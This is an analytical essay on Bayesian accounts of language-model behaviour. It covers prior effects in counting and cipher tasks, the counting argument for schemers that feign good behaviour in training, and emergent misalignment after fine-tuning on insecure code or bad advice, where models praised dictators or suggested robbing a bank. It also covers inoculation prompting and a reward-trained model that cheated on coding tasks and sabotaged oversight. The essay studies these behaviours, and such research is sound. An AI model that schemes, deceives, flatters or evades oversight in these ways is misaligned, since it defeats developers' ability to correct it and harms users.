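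In a deterministic task, only one output fits the input, so the prior P(output) shouldn't matter if a network has learned the likelihood perfectly. But networks rarely do. They usually give some probability to wrong outputs, and the prior then helps determine which output they produce.

Suppose a model is counting the letters in a list of 29, and its likelihood favours 29 over 30 by three to one. If 30 is four times as common as 29 in text, the posterior odds favour 30 by four to three, and the model gets the count wrong. If the list has 30 letters and the likelihood favours 30 by three to one, the posterior odds for 30 are twelve to one. The model should therefore do much better on lists of 30, even though the two tasks are practically the same.

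McCoy and colleagues tested this with lists of 1 to 100 letters or words. They estimated each number's frequency from a billion words of C4, a public collection of web text. When GPT-4 counted letters, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the number's frequency and 0.76 with the number's size. Accuracy was also much higher for common numbers than for their less common neighbours, even though the two groups had the same average size. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right for 97% of lists of 30 letters but only 17% of lists of 29.

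The same thing happened in other tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make a second set, and shuffled the words of that set to make a third. An older model, GPT-2, estimated the probability of each sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse the order of words, its accuracy was 97% if the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a shuffled one.

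This prior comes from web text and GPT-2, not from GPT-4's answers, so it avoids the circularity of the speed illusion. However, a critic could say that we don't need a Bayesian theory to expect a model to do better with familiar text. Two further results make the Bayesian account more convincing. McCoy and colleagues had predicted that output probability would matter more than input probability, and it did. For example, when GPT-4 reversed sentences, output probability had a large effect but input probability had no significant effect. In a separate test, they replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, so they could predict which wrong answer a model would give as well as that it would fail. When the coded sentence ended "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". In this test both models restored the likely word more often than they gave the correct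 one.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, both common in web text, but only 2% with a shift of two. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in C4. It scored 82% and 80% at sorting numbers into ascending and descending order, which are about equally common. These results fit the prediction, but they depend on how much practice the model had at each task, so they support Bayes' rule less directly than its counting mistakes do.

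The web text is also only a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which may explain one failed prediction. GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in C4. The theory predicted only the direction of each effect, because predicting its size would require knowing how imprecise the model's likelihood is.

### What changed with reasoning models

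GPT-4 had to answer most of these questions immediately. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model was often much more accurate than earlier ones, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On the shift cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to write more reasoning before improbable answers.

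Task frequency mattered less. On the original tests, o1-preview did about as well on the rare versions of tasks as on the common ones. A gap reappeared when the sorting task was made harder by using only words that begin with "i". The model also wrote far more reasoning when making acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, even though its accuracy was 99.9% for second letters and 100% for first letters.

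The results for o1-preview are good evidence that the effect was not specific to GPT-4. But McCoy and colleagues had thought that training for reasoning might weaken the effect, so a smaller effect would also have been consistent with their general approach. o1-preview is also more than two years old now, and current models may count 29 letters easily. If so, accuracy would no longer reveal the effect, although the amount of reasoning still might.

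### When the data fit both motives

Counting words in a collection of text is easy, but for some important questions about AI nobody knows what to count. Suppose an AI system behaves well throughout its training. It may have the goals its developers intended. Or it may have some other long-term goal and behave well only so that its developers won't modify it, in which case researchers call it a schemer. If both kinds of system would behave identically in training, the training data D have the same likelihood under each, and

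$$\frac{P(\text{schemer} \mid D)}{P(\text{intended} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{intended})}$$

The data cancel out, so the answer depends entirely on the prior.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines an argument for a high prior on scheming. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training protects its chance to pursue that goal later. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. The argument assumes that the system understands its training, has long-term goals, and can protect them by behaving well.

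Carlsmith relies on a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He thinks the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight, because there seem to be many ways to end up with one, unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems trained with the usual methods.

Counting goals gives a probability only if each goal has a weight. Suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals and one intended goal. If all 1,001 are equally probable, the chance of a scheming goal is 99.9%. If each scheming goal takes 20 more bits to specify than the intended goal, and each extra bit halves the prior, the chance is about 0.1%. If the intended goal is more complicated than the scheming goals, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suspect of human values, the chance is above 99.9%.

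In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against the equal weights by pointing out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, so by counting we should expect training to find one that fails. In practice it usually finds one that generalises, and even the seven-input networks of Mingard and colleagues predicted simple targets well.

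They also doubted that a network's goal is a separate component, which training could set to almost anything without changing the rest of the network. If "goal" is only a convenient description of many learned habits, it makes little sense to list possible goals and count them.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had made a similar counting argument in 2022, replied online that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights, or programs, instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complex ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise, and he thought it could still favour schemers.

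Hubinger's reply deals with the overfitting example, but he also concedes that a long list of possible goals proves little on its own. The argument depends on how much of weight space the schemers occupy. A count of rules can give a different answer from a count of weight settings, as in the white cat example, so anyone who appeals to equal probabilities has to say which things are equally probable and why.

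The hazy version doesn't strictly assume equal weights, but "many ways" has the same gap, because there are also many ways for a network to memorise its training data and fail on everything else. Carlsmith can reasonably answer that we have seen many networks generalise and have no comparable record for the motives of advanced systems. That is a reason to remain uncertain, but it does not support 25% over 2% or 60%.

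Nobody has measured the prior in question. The Oxford group could estimate a prior by random sampling only because its network was tiny. Random weights would almost never produce a working language model, let alone one that behaves well throughout training, and researchers have no agreed way to recognise a schemer whose behaviour never reveals it. Even measuring how much of weight space each solution occupies might not be enough, since the optimiser can favour one of two solutions that fit equally well.

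Random weights may also be the wrong place to start. Developers train a language model to behave well after it has learned from an enormous amount of text, and that earlier training has changed which motives are probable. Before this later training, researchers can sample from the model and count how often its characters behave well for ulterior reasons. But further training might not select characters in the same proportions as they appear in the model's writing.

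## Can a Bayesian account predict what fine-tuning does to a language model?

Before fine-tuning, a language model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writers, so it can write as a patient expert, a sulky teenager or a villain. Fine-tuning then seems to determine which of these characters answers the user. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic describe this in Bayesian terms. Several later studies of why models misbehave after fine-tuning have tested their description.

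### Training examples as evidence about a character

The persona selection model is a theory in which the hypotheses are the characters that the assistant in a dialogue could be. The prior is the probability that earlier training on text gave each character. A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and a response, and its likelihood under a character is the probability that the character would give that response to the prompt. Characters that fit the example gain probability and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution over characters, so a prompt given after fine-tuning can narrow it further, much as in the inference from prompts described earlier.

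To predict what fine-tuning will do, one asks what sort of person would give the responses in the training data, then expects the model to become more like that person in general. For example, suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. When a user asks about them, the model could reply that it doesn't know or that it can't say. Both replies keep the instructions secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues therefore predict that training on the first reply will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. A developer could test this by training a separate model on each reply and comparing the two.

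Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the assistant's character explains. In the strictest version of the theory, fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of characters, and the network remains a pure predictor of text. They call this "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence", partly because of an experiment in which a user promises to flip a coin and give the model a pleasant task for heads or a repugnant one for tails. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message, not the assistant's reply. In one case it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same network before fine-tuning typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Learning that the assistant dislikes a task gives no reason to expect the user's coin to land heads, so fine-tuning must have changed something besides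 the assistant's character.

It is also uncertain whether a network could pursue goals that belong to none of its characters. Networks that learn chess from random weights learn to win without any characters to draw on, so training can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Marks and colleagues think much more fine-tuning might do the same in language models. They did not notice their theory becoming less useful when developers greatly expanded fine-tuning in 2025, but they think it plausibly will.

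### Old names for birds

In 2025 Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples for three epochs. In each example the user asked for the name of a bird species, and the response was a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The model then behaved as if the current year were in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38. Other narrow datasets had similar effects. A model fine-tuned to give the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s, and one fine-tuned to name only Israeli dishes took Israel's side on political questions.

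Betley and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation. A modern assistant would hardly ever respond with only archaic bird names, so the fine-tuning data are far more probable if the assistant speaks like someone from the nineteenth century. But the data are just as probable if the assistant speaks that way only about birds.

Suppose a modern assistant gives an old name one time in 100, and either kind of nineteenth-century speaker gives one 50 times in 100. Each example with an old name then multiplies the odds of both nineteenth-century hypotheses against the modern one by 50. Suppose also that "nineteenth century everywhere" starts with a probability of one in a million and "nineteenth century only for birds" with one in ten million.

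| Bird examples | Modern | Nineteenth century everywhere | Nineteenth century only for birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 4 | 13% | 79% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 90.6% | 9.1% |
| 208 | practically 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% |

Five examples are enough to rule out the modern assistant. The other 203 make almost no difference, because the two remaining hypotheses give every bird name the same probability:

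$$\frac{P(\text{everywhere} \mid D)}{P(\text{only birds} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{everywhere})}{P(D \mid \text{only birds})} \times \frac{10}{1} = 1 \times 10$$

A million bird examples would leave this ratio at ten to one, and the model would answer questions about recent inventions as a nineteenth-century speaker about 91% of the time. If the ratio had started at one to ten, the same data would have given about 9%. The result therefore depends on the prior, and anyone who chooses the prior after reading the answer about the telegraph has not made a prediction.

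Betley and colleagues suggest two ways to determine the ratio independently. One is to look at the earlier training text, which contains many nineteenth-century speakers and presumably none who sounds nineteenth-century only when discussing birds. The other is to measure how large a change in the weights each behaviour needs. They cite a 2025 experiment by Edward Turner's team on malicious medical advice, in which misbehaviour confined to medicine required larger weights than general misbehaviour to fit the training data equally well. Nobody had done this for the birds when they wrote. They acknowledge that their "post hoc explanation is different from being able to predict in advance", and they offer no general theory of what a new dataset will do.

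The arithmetic implies a prediction that would be easy to check. If the fully nineteenth-century speaker would give an ordinary modern answer on another subject one time in 50, and the other speaker nearly always, then adding one example of such an answer lowers the ratio from 10:1 to about 1:5. A second example lowers it to about 1:250. A couple of ordinary examples among the 208 should therefore confine the change to birds. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps instead of multiplying odds, so it would probably need more than two. The number needed would be a rough measure of how far fine-tuning is from Bayes' rule.

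### Careless code and general malice

In February 2025, Jan Betley and another group of colleagues reported emergent misalignment, which follows the same pattern with worse consequences. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, puts the rate of misaligned answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure or when insecure code was presented as educational.

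Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that code was not essential. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they produced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on harmful medical, legal and security advice. 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same subjects.

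Marks and colleagues explain this by asking who would slip a security flaw into someone's code. Such a person might be malicious or sarcastic, and is unlikely to be a competent and ethical assistant. This explanation predicts the right direction of change, but it does not easily account for how often the model is misaligned. If a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to produce each example, 6,000 independent examples multiply the odds of malice by 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. Yet four fifths of the answers to the selected questions were not misaligned. A defender can reply that malicious people usually behave normally, or that much of the prior was on "malicious only in code", in which case a prior ratio of one to four between general malice and malice only in code gives 20%. Either reply could be adjusted to fit any rate.

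Wang and colleagues also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A Bayesian account can explain this, since absurd advice could also come from someone joking, and models trained on it did give more satirical answers. But as with the speed illusion, the account could also have explained the opposite result.

Adding 200 benign examples after the insecure code completely suppressed the misalignment. On the Bayesian account, 200 examples can undo the effect of 6,000 because the 6,000 give no information about whether the malice extends beyond code, so a few examples from other subjects can settle it. The rival explanation is that later training examples have more influence. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever the order of the examples, so researchers could test between these explanations by putting the 200 examples first. If the model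 still became misaligned, the order of training would explain the result better than the evidence the examples provide.

### Asking for the bad code

The educational control is the best result for the Bayesian account. Suppose a malicious character starts with a probability of 1%. If the user hasn't asked for flawed code, and each flawed program is ten times as likely to come from a malicious assistant as from an honest one, three of them raise the probability of malice to 91%. If the user has asked for flawed code to teach a class, an honest assistant would supply it as readily as a malicious one. The likelihoods are equal, so the probability of malice stays at 1% even after 6,000 examples. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully.

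Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the idea into a general method. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to every training example, then remove the instruction when they test the model. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

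Tan and colleagues also tried a placebo, to check whether the mere presence of an instruction prevented the misalignment. The effective instruction said that the model's code often contains a subtle error. The placebo was worded almost identically but did not mention errors, and it did not prevent the misalignment. The instruction's meaning therefore matters, as the Bayesian explanation requires.

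This is a real success, but the explanation came after the result. The first study of emergent misalignment already used the educational data as a control, a year before the persona selection model appeared. Tan and colleagues present inoculation as an explanation of that earlier finding, and neither they nor Marks and colleagues cite a prediction recorded before that finding.

Tan and colleagues came closer to a prediction by training an artificial association into a small open model. They first taught it to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish, with one of these two sentences as the inoculation. If the earlier training supplies the explanation for the new data, "You are Bob" should account for the Spanish and "You are Alice" for the capitals. Both sentences shifted learning in the expected direction.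 "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was clearly weaker, and nobody has explained why.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a rule that people can apply before training. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that bring out a trait more strongly in the original model are better at inoculating against it. The Bayesian account would lead us to expect this, but the result also fits the explanation that Tan and colleagues prefer, in which the instruction makes the data less surprising, so training changes the model less generally. That explanation is about the size of the update and doesn't require a character. Experiments so far don't separate it from the Bayesian one.

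Other results fit the account less well. Tan and colleagues found that instructions mentioning "malice" worked better than ones mentioning only "evil", which is hard to derive from any plausible prior over characters. When Nadaf fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion weights, putting the insecure code in an educational setting did not reduce misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after the insecure code alone. Misalignment is weak in models of this size, so the comparison may be poor evidence about larger ones, but the result that best supports the account evidently doesn't hold in every model.

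Inoculated models can also still show the behaviour. In one setting in *Conditional misalignment*, they gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, against 11% without inoculation, and some harmless-looking instructions raised the rate. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the behaviour returned on prompts that put the model into an internal state like the one produced by the inoculated training examples. Similarity of internal state predicted this better than similarity of wording. The finding is a correlation in one family of models and two behaviours. It suggests that inoculation teaches a model when to misbehave, which a Bayesian could describe as learning that the assistant does what the instruction asks.

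### Looking for the character

If fine-tuning selects a character that already exists, the network should contain something corresponding to that character before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations, which they named the toxic persona feature, that is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues found comparable directions in open models. In one of these models, strengthening a single direction made 62% of its answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had.

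Nadaf's test is stricter because he fixed the directions before any fine-tuning. He gave the original model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and took the directions from the differences in its activations. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing randomly chosen directions left it at 27.5%. But removing Nadaf's directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have destroyed its ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf also found that the loss was about seven times as curved along these directions as along random ones, whereas the strongest version of the inference account predicts that it should be flat there, letting the character change freely.

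These experiments make it likely that fine-tuning reuses something from earlier training, but they don't show that it weighs evidence. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the harmful directions, and found stories of villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Human authorship probably doesn't explain the difference, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the most downvoted chemistry answers on Stack Exchange caused more misalignment than the most upvoted. Format seems to matter more, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that switching the same content between advice and code, in either direction, reduced misalignment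 by about half on average.

The persona account needs a rule, stated before the training run, for which texts count as evidence about the assistant. A defender can reasonably say that a novel about a villain is no such evidence. But Marks and colleagues also expect stories about admirable AI systems to improve the assistant, and they cite an experiment in which descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour in the early training text made the assistant's behaviour better or worse, respectively.

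The resulting character is not always coherent either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned an open model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, or on harmful legal or security advice, chose the aligned description every time. Yet when given ten attempts at each test question, the legal and security models gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own only 14% of the time.

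Even if the persona account allows for a hypocritical villain who always claims to be good, it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on security advice should select that villain while fine-tuning on sports advice selects an honest one. Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-description correspond to nearly unrelated directions in the activations, so fine-tuning may be able to change one without the other.

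Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They asked models to play 100 different people and answer a morality questionnaire as each one, using a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A change in the assistant's own character would not explain why its portrayals of other people became cruder. Since training on secure code also produced much of this effect, part of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself.

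One study, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), derived a new prediction from the theory and tested it. If bad behaviour in a narrow area selects a bad character, good behaviour in a narrow area should select a good one. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training. Fine-tuning it to respond well to two types of request, those involving harassment and those involving illegal acts, made it safer on a general benchmark and on types of harm that the researchers had removed from the data. The models also adopted the moral outlook of their training examples. Those trained on consequentialist responses, which judge acts by their results, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones. This supports the idea that narrow examples carry information about a whole character, although the safety gains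 might instead come from ordinary generalisation from one kind of refusal to another.

### Forecasts made from the original model

Several groups have forecast the effects of fine-tuning from measurements of the original model, mostly without priors or posteriors. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, answers tended to be less harmful the farther the prompt was from the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73. The researchers calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so a forecast for a single prompt would be less accurate. Distance also did not predict how harmfulness changed when they paraphrased a question or added a few random words to it. A direction they fitted to the fine-tuned model's answers did better, but finding it requires fine-tuning the model first.

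The same researchers use distance to argue against the persona account. They made original models misbehave by telling them to be evil or by putting eight evil answers in the prompt. Harm then no longer fell reliably with distance. The correlation averaged −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the eight answers, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on a general evil character. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian updating, because openly evil answers and insecure code are different evidence. A fair comparison would put the insecure code itself in the prompt.

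Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations as it read each question to predict how harmful its answer would be after fine-tuning. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness. The researchers also point out that harmful datasets don't all produce nearly the same pattern across questions, as they would if the original model alone determined the outcome. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood matters as well as the prior, but the researchers didn't estimate either as a probability.

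Nadaf forecast the outcome of fine-tuning from the direction of the first training step. For each test question, he calculated how far that step would shift the model towards a misaligned answer, and compared this with the shift after up to 375 steps. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.80. The first step on insecure code also pushed slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on identical code with an educational framing. But the forecast mostly reflected which questions are easy to shift in any direction, and a first step on harmless chat pushed harder towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code, when it should have pushed least if the size of the push measured evidence of malice.

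*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares ways to predict, before a training run, whether a given dataset will produce a given failure in a given model. The forecaster can be a leading language model, the target model itself, or a method that also uses results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same data. One version combines such signals with how often the failure occurred in the weaker models and how often the target already shows it. Those frequencies serve as a prior, and they are not derived from the behaviour being forecast. Someone who prefers to reason about characters could test their predictions in the same way.

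### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

For one kind of fine-tuning the link with Bayes' rule is a theorem. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that it doesn't lose its fluency in pursuit of a high score. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of response x, q(x) the new model's, r(x) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

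$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Now define

$$q^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

with Z chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log q*(x) − β log p(x) + β log Z. Substituting this into the first formula, the terms in p cancel and leave

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

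The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the best possible result. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) in place of the likelihood. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues made this argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for any penalty weight.

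Suppose the original model gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1. A has reward 0, B has reward 1, and β is 0.5. The prior times the likelihood is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × e² = 0.739 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. A model with these probabilities has an objective of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the original model and −0.15 for a model that always gives B, whose penalty exceeds its reward. With β = 0.1, the optimal model gives B more than 99.9% of the time.

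If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the original model, like the ratio of the two nineteenth-century speakers. For example, an honest response and a deceptive one that score equally well would keep their original odds relative to each other.

The theorem describes the best distribution, but the network may be unable to represent it, and training may stop before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Without any penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the original model affects the result only through the path training takes. The "likelihood" also depends on what the scoring program rewards. If it rewards flattery, even an exact Bayesian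 update will favor flattering responses.

The theorem covers only the prompts used in training, which is its most serious gap for forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers in one narrow subject at a time, and in many cases it became misaligned on unrelated questions. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. The objective contains no term for those unrelated questions, so the theorem is equally compatible with a model that answers them all perfectly. Predicting the misalignment requires the informal argument about characters, which doesn't always give a clear answer. When Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.
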